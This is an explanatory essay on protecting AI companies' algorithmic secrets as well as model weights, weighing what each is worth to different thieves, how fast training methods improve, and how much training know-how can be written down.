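# Protecting AI research secrets beyond model weights

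## What are algorithmic secrets, and how do they differ from model weights?

A company that trains a large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has two things a rival might want. One is the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. The other is the knowledge of how to make a similar model, such as which design to choose, how to prepare the training text, which settings keep training stable, and which promising ideas fail. Researchers call the unpublished part of that knowledge algorithmic secrets. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) observed that such findings increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. They thought security for algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected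 than security for weights.

A model's weights are stored as a single large file. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its weights, lists 1.6 trillion of them for its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and uses only four bits for most of them, so the file takes up a little over 0.8 terabytes. A company that wants to keep such a file private can store it on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than nine days to copy the DeepSeek file. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's account of how it protects Claude's weights, describes this control and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights.

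A training recipe has no such bottleneck. It sits in source code on developers' machines, in design notes, in chat messages, on slides for leadership and in the memories of the people who worked it out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the US research organization RAND, points out that each copy has its own weakness, since a thief can take the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. Even under that one-megabyte limit, a page of pseudocode would get out in a fraction of a second.

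### What goes into a model

Developers use compute, data and methods to build a model. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Data is the text, code and images the model learns from. Methods are everything that determines how the compute turns the data into a capable model. Algorithmic secrets are methods that their owners keep private.

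The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining is the first and largest training run, and it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behavior, using less compute but a great deal of human labor. Finally, developers build the model into a product, release it and keep updating it. Running the finished model for a user is called inference. Each stage has its own methods, which developers may keep secret.

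### RAND's definition

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for any new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems noticeably better by making them cheaper to build or run, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and the working implementation. It excludes compute, the weights themselves and general machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

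It also excludes raw datasets but includes methods for handling data. A filter that picks which web pages are worth training on is therefore an insight, but a company's collection of web pages is not. The distinction is probably less clear in practice, since someone who obtained the filtered collection could compare it with the open web and infer much of the filter.

RAND sorts insights into three groups by the stage at which they apply. The examples below are all public now, but each was once known only to the people who worked it out.

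#### Pretraining and training time

Mixture-of-experts is a change to a model's design. In an ordinary network, every parameter (weight) helps process every token (a word or piece of one). A mixture-of-experts network splits part of each layer into parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token, because its router picks two of eight experts. The amount of computation depends on the 13 billion active parameters, while the memory required and the model's capacity to store knowledge depend on all 47 billion.

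The savings grow with scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A standard way of counting, which *MoRE* (2026), a paper on cheaper routers, also uses, charges six FLOP for each active parameter and each token. That puts the run at roughly

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

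With every parameter active, the same text would have cost about 33 times as much.

Compute-optimal scaling uses the same arithmetic. If compute is about $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, then a developer with a fixed compute budget can double the model's size by halving the training text, or the reverse. Experiments published in 2022 found that the best balance used more text per parameter than was common at the time. The finding is roughly a ratio, which anyone who knows it can pass on in one sentence.

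Data filtering uses software to remove duplicates, junk and harmful text before training begins. RAND gives the example of C4, a public collection of web text, where choices about what to discard significantly changed the performance of models trained on it.

#### Post-training

The main tool here is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalize outputs they don't. The rewards may come from human preferences or from automated checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. This method is common knowledge, but the recipe built around it can be quite specific. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, each on curated examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model to match all the specialists, which is a form of distillation, the training of one model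 on the outputs of another. DeepSeek published this recipe, but if a company kept a similar one private, its secret would include the order of the steps as much as any single step.

#### Inference and deployment

Speculative decoding makes a model answer faster, with no other change that users notice. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Checking the tokens together takes less time than producing them one by one.

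The three groups overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put both mixture-of-experts and distillation under pretraining in one place and under inference in another. That is reasonable, because a design that developers choose before training can keep saving money every time somebody uses the model. The grouping is best treated as a rough guide to where in a company the secrets sit.

### What the list underplays

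RAND's definition covers any know-how that would speed up an outsider, but its examples are mostly named methods with their own papers, and much of what a company knows is never named.

Negative results are the clearest example. DeepSeek put the compute for the final training run of its earlier V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding prior research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component to see whether it matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this figure with an analysts' estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Failed experiments explain only part of that gap, since the same hardware is also used for customers and later models, but some of the money went to learning which approaches don't work.

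Companies occasionally publish an algorithmic secret. *DeepSeek-V4* describes hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information from layer to layer. When many layers were stacked, the plain version frequently made training numerically unstable. DeepSeek fixed this by constraining the matrix that mixes the channel so that each row and column sums to one, which stops the signal from growing. Even without the fix, knowing that the plain version is often unstable in deep networks would save a rival some expensive training runs.

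Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They look like trivia, and they can make or break a method. The router in *MoRE* replaces one large table of numbers with two thin ones. The obvious way to set it up was to fill both tables with random starting values of the usual spread, 0.02. That noticeably worsened the model's predictions on held-out text and shifted the best learning rate as well. The repair was to choose the two spreads, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, so that the router's outputs vary as much as those of the ordinary router:

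$$\sigma_1 \sigma_2 = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{r}},$$

where $r$ is the width of the thin tables. For $r = 64$ and equal spreads this gives 0.05. So someone who had copied the design and kept the usual 0.02 might well have concluded that the design was poor.

The same paper shows how much compute it takes to find such a number. The learning rate for each configuration was chosen by testing four candidates on 2 billion tokens each before a full run of 40 billion, which added about a fifth to the compute used. The search selected 0.001 every time, so anyone who already knew that value could have skipped the search.

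Evaluation know-how is the ability to tell whether a change helped. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers in post-training typically alternate between applying a technique and running tests until the model meets their specification. The report also warns that many public tests are outdated, or contaminated because models have trained on the questions. Even with the results of fifty experiments, a company may pick the wrong one if it lacks private tests that predict how a model will do in real use.

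Research plans record which directions a laboratory is funding, which it has dropped and what it will try next, but they contain no methods. A rival who reads them learns where to look, which can be very valuable for a few months and nearly worthless afterward.

### Six properties

Because insights differ so much, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each one by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard the insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it.

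- *Size* is how much information the insight contains. A tuning trick fits into a few sentences. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody carries out in their head.
- *Access* is how many people need the insight to do their jobs. Three researchers can keep an untested idea among themselves, but a technique for spreading training across thousands of chips has to reach the engineers who run those chips.
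- *Medium* is where the insight lives. A value like the 0.05 above would sit in a configuration file, while the reason for it might exist only in the memory of whoever ran the experiments.
- *Observability* is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the product. Some training tricks leave no visible trace. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave away their basic idea to anyone who used one.
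- *Transferability* is how well the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. DeepSeek used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, for its R1 model in 2025 and again for V4. The fast routing code in *MoRE*, by contrast, beats the standard version only when the router picks fewer than sixteen experts per token.
- *Shelf life* is how long the insight stays an advantage. It can end because something better comes along or because somebody else finds the same thing. On the first count Adam, a 2014 algorithm for updating weights, has lasted very well: the *MoRE* experiments used a refinement of it in 2026. On the second count nobody can know, because its inventors published it.

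RAND found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Its main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the 2017 design used in nearly all current language models. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that a similarly compact idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding rests on the judgment of twenty experts and a few famous cases, but the reasoning is sound even without measurements. Weights are valuable, but their size makes them among the hardest files to move. An idea's value doesn't depend on its length, so a company that guards only its few largest assets will miss some of its best ones. RAND's catalog of attack routes therefore gives much of its space to conversation and ordinary carelessness.

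### Trade secrets in law

"Secret" also has a narrower legal meaning. The US federal definition is in section 1839 of govinfo's *Title 18*, the official text of the criminal code. It covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, including plans, methods, techniques, processes and codes, whether or not anybody has written them down. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A company that leaves its methods unprotected may therefore have no trade secret to defend.

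The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, allows a novel combination of public information to be a trade secret even if every piece of it is generally known. A training recipe assembled entirely from published methods can therefore qualify. Facts that an employee has memorized can also qualify, but skills and abilities developed on the job cannot. Most of what an experienced researcher knows falls somewhere between memorized facts and general skills, and a court would have to decide its status case by case.

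The law forbids taking a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by examining it. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, notes that every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering. A patent binds even someone who made the same invention independently, but the inventor has to publish the invention to get one. A company that chooses secrecy instead has no claim against a rival that reaches the same method through its own experiments. Both companies then hold the secret lawfully, and if either publishes it, both lose trade secret protection.

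## Which is worth more to a thief, the weights or the methods behind them?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model the same day, or retrain it for purposes its developer would refuse, without doing any research. Stealing a training method doesn't provide a working model, but the method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company that had stolen the technique before its inventors described it publicly could have made each of its later language models much more usable.

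The weights go out of date, though, and the method is useless to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

Weights lose value as training gets cheaper. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a company that kept up with the field could match a $100 million model for about $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after that. Prices for customers have fallen similarly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark (a standard test of ability) and cost about a tenth as much to use.

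### The early arguments

The best-known early argument for putting methods first is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would not help China much. He expected weights to matter once companies had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work, and especially once a stolen model could do AI research itself. But he also expected companies to find the key methods for AGI years before they trained it, so he argued that the methods needed strong protection first.

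Aschenbrenner estimated that methods were improving about threefold each year, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He thought that lead could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that US limits on chip exports raised compute costs for Chinese developers about threefold.

He also predicted that companies' AI capabilities would drift far apart because the leading companies had stopped publishing, but that has not happened among the richest. In September 2026 *AI software progress*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put OpenAI's best model at 166 on its combined index of benchmarks and Anthropic's at 164. Perhaps the secrets leaked, rivals found the same things, or the secrets were worth less than he thought, but the scores alone don't show which.

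In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for more help against industrial espionage, and added that thieves might already be succeeding. He gave no example, and he had an interest in making the threat sound serious.

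The figure is plausible all the same. If a method has a compute multiplier of $m$, a training run that would have cost $C$ now costs $C/m$, so the saving is

$$C\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

A 2x method saves $100 million on a $200 million run, and a 1.2x method saves the same on a $600 million run. Amodei wrote in his essay that every leading company regularly finds such methods, often worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Budgets have also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. If a tenth of that had gone into one training run, a 1.2x method would have been worth about $170 million. As Amodei pointed out, companies rarely keep the saving and instead train a smarter model for the same money, so the dollar figure is best read as extra budget.

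Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued for putting weights first in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He suspected that protecting most secrets would cost too much because they leak so easily. He also thought secrets matter only because they help people make or use weights, on hardware that governments can watch. His argument is mainly about what a company can defend, and it does not show that methods are worth less to a thief.

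EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had delayed pretraining a new base model for over a month to strengthen its defenses against weight theft.

### Effective compute

Effective compute puts methods and hardware on one scale. If a developer uses $C$ FLOP, and its methods are $a$ times as efficient as some reference set, then

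$$\text{effective compute} = a \times C.$$

DeepSeek-V4's training run used roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP. A method that doubled compute efficiency would have made that run as good as one of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the old methods.

A multiplier can also be turned into time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a multiplier of $m$ equals

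$$8 \log_2 m \ \text{months}$$

of the whole field's progress. A 2x secret is worth eight months. Three separate 1.5x secrets multiply to $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$, which is worth about 14 months. Small finds add up too: four 1.2x tricks make about 2.1x, so a thief who copies a codebase full of minor improvements may do as well as one who steals a single famous idea.

Multiplying assumes that the secrets don't overlap, but two filters that remove the same junk text from the training data are worth little more than one. The eight-month figure also covers the whole field, and companies published most of their important methods until about 2023, so it mostly reflects progress from methods that a thief could have read about in published work. It shows how much methods matter, but it is much weaker evidence of how much *secret* methods matter.

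### How fast do methods improve?

Newer estimates mostly show faster progress, but they disagree widely. Anson Ho reviews several of them, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess, counting both pretraining and post-training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

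The usual way to measure progress in methods is to pick a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models qualify for the comparison, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation from that pair alone would give an improvement of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times, per year. The paper's main statistical method gives about 6x per year.

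The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He fitted a separate trend to each capability level and averaged the trends, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more. Catching up means reaching a level that somebody else has already reached, which is easier than going beyond it, partly because developers can distill a larger existing model.

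At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports training experiments with older and newer designs. The results imply a total gain of about 3,360x over a decade (2.2x a year), compared with the 22,000x an earlier study found.

The last column below shows what the three 1.5x secrets would be worth at each pace.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Value of a 3.4x gain |
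|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2x | 10 months | 18 months |
| Figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2.8x | 8 months | 14 months |
| Amodei | 4x | 6 months | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 5 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10x | 4 months | 6 months |
| MIRI (catching up only) | 60x | 2 months | 4 months |

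The faster the field moves, the shorter the lead a given secret provides. Stolen weights also lose value faster, because rivals can match them sooner.

Ho suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data. If so, a stolen recipe may be worth less than its multiplier suggests, because the thief would still have to make or buy the data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data.

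A method's multiplier can also depend on how much compute is used with it. In the *On the Origin* experiments, switching from the LSTM, an older kind of language model, to the transformer cut the compute needed by 6.3x at $10^{15}$ FLOP and by 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$. That switch accounts for 72 percent of the decade's progress on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from the rebalancing of model size against training text that the field adopted in 2022. Everything else combined gave 2.6x. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the largest experiments used only about $10^{18}$ FLOP and the decade's total relies on extending the trend to $10^{23}$. Still, if big ideas help most at large scale, the same stolen secret is worth more to a thief with a large cluster. Some methods work at every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example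 of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range and helped even the small networks of 2016.

### The "secret sauce" study

The best direct evidence on what private methods are worth comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

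$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and $c$ is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which counts a rise from 90 to 95 percent as larger than a rise from 50 to 55. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in the same one of three periods, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The term $\nu_j$, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models from one developer. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is specific to the individual model.

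Any of these effects converts into a compute multiplier. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and a model from the latest period scored 0.69 higher than one from the earliest with the same compute and the same developer. The multiplier for shared progress is therefore

$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5.$$

Developers differed much more. Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a baseline of small developers, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

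At the frontier, though, compute mattered far more than any of this. Mertens and colleagues compared the best early model in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, and by their estimate it explained 77 percent of the earlier model's performance and 88 percent of the later one's. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance. Shared progress and OpenAI's own advantage contributed modestly, and GPT-4.5 used its compute rather inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

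The pattern was the opposite below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and developer-specific advantages contributed about equally. When smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell almost 8,000-fold.

If the study is right, weights or chips are worth more than methods to a thief who wants to lead the field, but not to one who wants a decent model cheaply. That conclusion is uncertain for several reasons.

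The "secret sauce" is not necessarily secret, because it covers every lasting difference between developers, including good engineering. Most of the models also came from a public leaderboard for models with downloadable weights. For example, Ho mentions that Microsoft trained its small Phi models on synthetic text written by other models. Compute counts usually leave out the work of the larger model that writes the text, so some of Microsoft's 60x may be uncounted compute.

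The estimates are also weakest for the companies whose secrets people worry about most. The study's results imply multipliers of about 10x for OpenAI and 9x for Anthropic, but the margins of error are so wide that either company may have no advantage. Neither company publishes its training compute, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Compute was still the main driver when they excluded the 16 models with such estimates, but this also removed many of the models the frontier result is about.

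One test can't represent all abilities. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on competition mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the spread between individual models rose from 41x to 186x.

The data also stop in March 2025, and the researchers excluded ten reasoning models because they could not measure the compute those models use while answering. The exclusion leaves out reasoning, perhaps the most valuable method of the period. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) that OpenAI's o1 did as well on a set of graduate-level science questions as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the pretraining compute. They think the reasoning training added less than 20 percent to the compute. Their central estimate of the gain across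 tests and companies is about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x, and part of it comes from letting the model think for longer. Mertens and colleagues report that when they include the ten models, frontier progress appears less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

The most serious problem is that the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate. The equation assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. If some methods help more at large scale, as the transformer did, the regression counts part of their value as compute. The study's results suggest this may be happening. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope, the growth in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 explains roughly 70 percent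 of the improvement rather than all of it, and the multiplier for shared progress rises from 7.5x to about 50x. Estimates from only 61 models aren't very reliable, but these show how much the answer can change.

Companies that find good methods spend more on training, as Amodei observed, so some of the compute at the frontier is there because of the methods. This makes the two even harder to separate. If all the leading companies know a trick, the regression counts it as shared progress even when no outsider knows it, yet a newcomer could gain a great deal by stealing it.

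### Who gains most from each?

A rich rival laboratory should usually prefer the methods. Its own models are probably only a few months behind, so another company's weights would give it a small and temporary advantage. A stolen method would make all its training spending more productive, and the biggest ideas are most useful at its scale. The main uncertainty is how much it would learn, since it may already have discovered half of what it steals. The weights would still be of some use, because it could work out some of the methods from them and distill the model without limit.

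The choice is harder for a state short of chips. Better methods let it do more with the chips it has, and Aschenbrenner thought they were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. But suppose its best developer can use $10^{25}$ FLOP for a training run while a foreign rival can use $10^{26}$. Three stolen secrets that each make training 1.5 times as efficient would raise the developer's effective compute to $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about a third of the rival's run, and the rival has those methods too. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. A state with less compute can also run fewer experiments, so it will find fewer new methods of its own.

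Stealing the weights gives the state the result of the rival's $10^{26}$ FLOP training run. The more frontier performance depends on compute, the more valuable this theft is, because the state gets a model it lacked the compute to train. It would still need chips to run the model, and Brundage noted that most AI hardware is used to run models rather than train them. So the state could have a frontier model but might not be able to offer it to millions of people. I would expect the state to gain more from one theft of current weights than from one theft of methods, and a steady supply of methods to be worth more than the weights only if the state also expected to get more chips.

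A small group, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist cell, can't train a frontier model, so it has no direct use for most pretraining secrets, though it could sell them to someone with the chips to use them. It also has less need to steal weights than it once did, because it can download DeepSeek-V4 for free and run it on a single large server. Stolen weights would help only to the extent that they outperform the best public model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry more about such a group getting post-training and inference methods, which take few resources to apply and could make a free model considerably more capable.

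## How much of the know-how can be written down at all?

Comparing the value of weights and methods assumes that a thief who has a method can make it work, but that often takes skill that no file contains. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Polanyi had a political motive. He feared that governments would take over science, and he argued that they could not run it well because they could never possess such personal knowledge.

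In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Most cyclists could not explain how they ride, and people don't learn to ride from a manual.

Whether know-how can be written down matters a great deal for security. If people just haven't bothered to record it, a thief can steal it as soon as somebody writes it down, but if they can't record it, the thief has to learn it from them or work it out again.

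### The laser that nobody built from papers

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser (a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design early in 1970 after keeping it classified for two years. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

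In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone. He mentions several failed attempts but gives no exact number. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Four of the twelve links Collins traced between laboratories involved a person making a long-term move. One visit was often not enough, and builders whose lasers failed would telephone and visit again.

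The hosts couldn't say much about what to copy, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought insignificant. Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where the capacitor sits. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Builders with only the diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead stopped the laser from working.

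Hosts could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found that precision impossible to achieve. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

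Some of the missing detail was left out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something and never enough for others to do it. So the failures don't show that adequate instructions were impossible to write. One later article came close to providing them, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even then, the American laboratory that tried to follow it first telephoned the authors, and after the call it switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Collins published before he knew whether that laser worked.

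Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations die away in it, about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated the result in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Bombs from documents

Nuclear weapons designers kept better records than the laser builders and had far more reason to. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the US weapons laboratories for a study first published in 1995. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines, on some of the fastest computers in the world, yet they considered a prediction pretty good if the size of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and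 in the late 1980s the country had about fifty good ones. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the craft but failed because the craft was "too dynamic".

These people had an interest in saying so, because a ban on nuclear testing was under discussion and designers who wanted to keep testing could argue that their judgment depended on the tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, but they found that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists might have gained from claiming that the programs were enough, but they didn't claim it.

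Iraq failed to build a nuclear bomb even though it had many of the documents. Its program began in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained weapons-related computer programs, and bought suitable furnaces, a press for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but no practical final one. The core it was considering was so close to a chain reaction that one inspector did not want to be around if it fell off a desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the trouble to a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the program never made enough nuclear material for a bomb. There is also no evidence that Iraq had a complete blueprint.

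US officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a warhead that had already worked in a test. Pakistani engineers still took several years to master implosion, the technique of squeezing the nuclear core with precisely timed explosives. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that won't usually stop a state with money, time and determination.

### How far this holds for AI

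It would be reasonable to expect much less tacit knowledge in AI training than in laser building, because a training recipe is already code and can be copied exactly, while no two lasers are quite alike.

The best public record of what a training run involves is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models. It describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for nearly a month. The team had tested its changes on shorter runs, but it still ran into problems.

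Training speed collapsed within hours of launch because the full 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the fast storage that the team shared with others. Moving the data helped only partly, because the program that fed text to the chips also ran worse the longer the planned run was, which nobody could have seen in the short tests. The team switched to an older program, but the loss, a measure of prediction error, then became noisier. This reminded the team of a shuffling bug from a few years before, and they found that the new fault was closely related.

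The most expensive fault did not show up in the loss. About 1 trillion tokens in, SmolLM3 was improving steadily but scoring worse than the team's older model, which was little more than half its size, had at the same stage. SmolLM3 was too big for one chip, so the team had split it across pairs of chips, and the software had used the same random seed to set the starting weights on both. The team found the fault within a day of noticing the gap, and fixing it took a couple of lines of code, but they had to start the run again and lost about a tenth of the planned training.

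Only people who had trained a similar model before and kept its intermediate scores would have known that anything was wrong. An outsider with the same code and data would probably have finished the run and ended up with a mediocre model.

Published advice also failed to carry over. Earlier research had recommended that a quarter of the training text be computer code, since code seemed to improve other skills. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests fell significantly, and the team settled on 10 percent. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on the playbook, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that really matter never reach the final paper.

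*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much papers leave out. It examined 23 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, for which experts had listed 8,921 separate requirements for reproducing the results. The papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of these requirements. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of the gaps.

But hyperparameters are numbers, which anyone can write down, so the 45.4 percent measures what researchers choose to leave out more than what they can't put into words. Liu and colleagues also tested AI agents on reproducing published work. The agents succeeded 57.4 percent of the time with the paper and its code, and 64.4 percent of the time with a fuller and better organized record. The remaining failures could come from knowledge that nobody recorded or from the limits of the agents, and the test can't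 separate the two.

### Why the craft is easier to copy than a laser

Anyone who copies Hugging Face's code today gets the corrected random seeds without knowing there was ever a problem. The laser builders had no equivalent, so they could copy every visible part and still end up with a laser that didn't work, as one British group did before giving up.

Many of the most valuable methods take little skill to pass on. For example, an experienced team that is told the best ratio of training text to parameters can test it on a small model.

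Tacit knowledge also tends to get built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the method laboratories use to copy DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but later laboratories could buy a machine. Open-source software has done something similar for training. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven public model, because thousands of earlier experiments have already exposed its faults, and estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. It also offers a free manual of nearly 100 pages on training with many chips. The manual is based on more than 4,000 experiments using up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

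These tools have limits. The seed bug was in Hugging Face's open-source training software, so anyone who used that software also got the bug. The public manuals cover training on hundreds of chips, far fewer than leading companies use, and Hugging Face notes that larger training runs become unstable more often. No leading company has published a comparable log of its biggest runs, so there is the least evidence about the runs whose secrets are probably worth the most.

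AI developers can practice much more than weapons designers could. Nuclear tests were rare, expensive and politically awkward, but a team with spare chips can run small experiments every day. In Hugging Face's experience, teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. A thief can therefore learn the missing skills fairly quickly with plenty of compute, but has little chance to practice without it.

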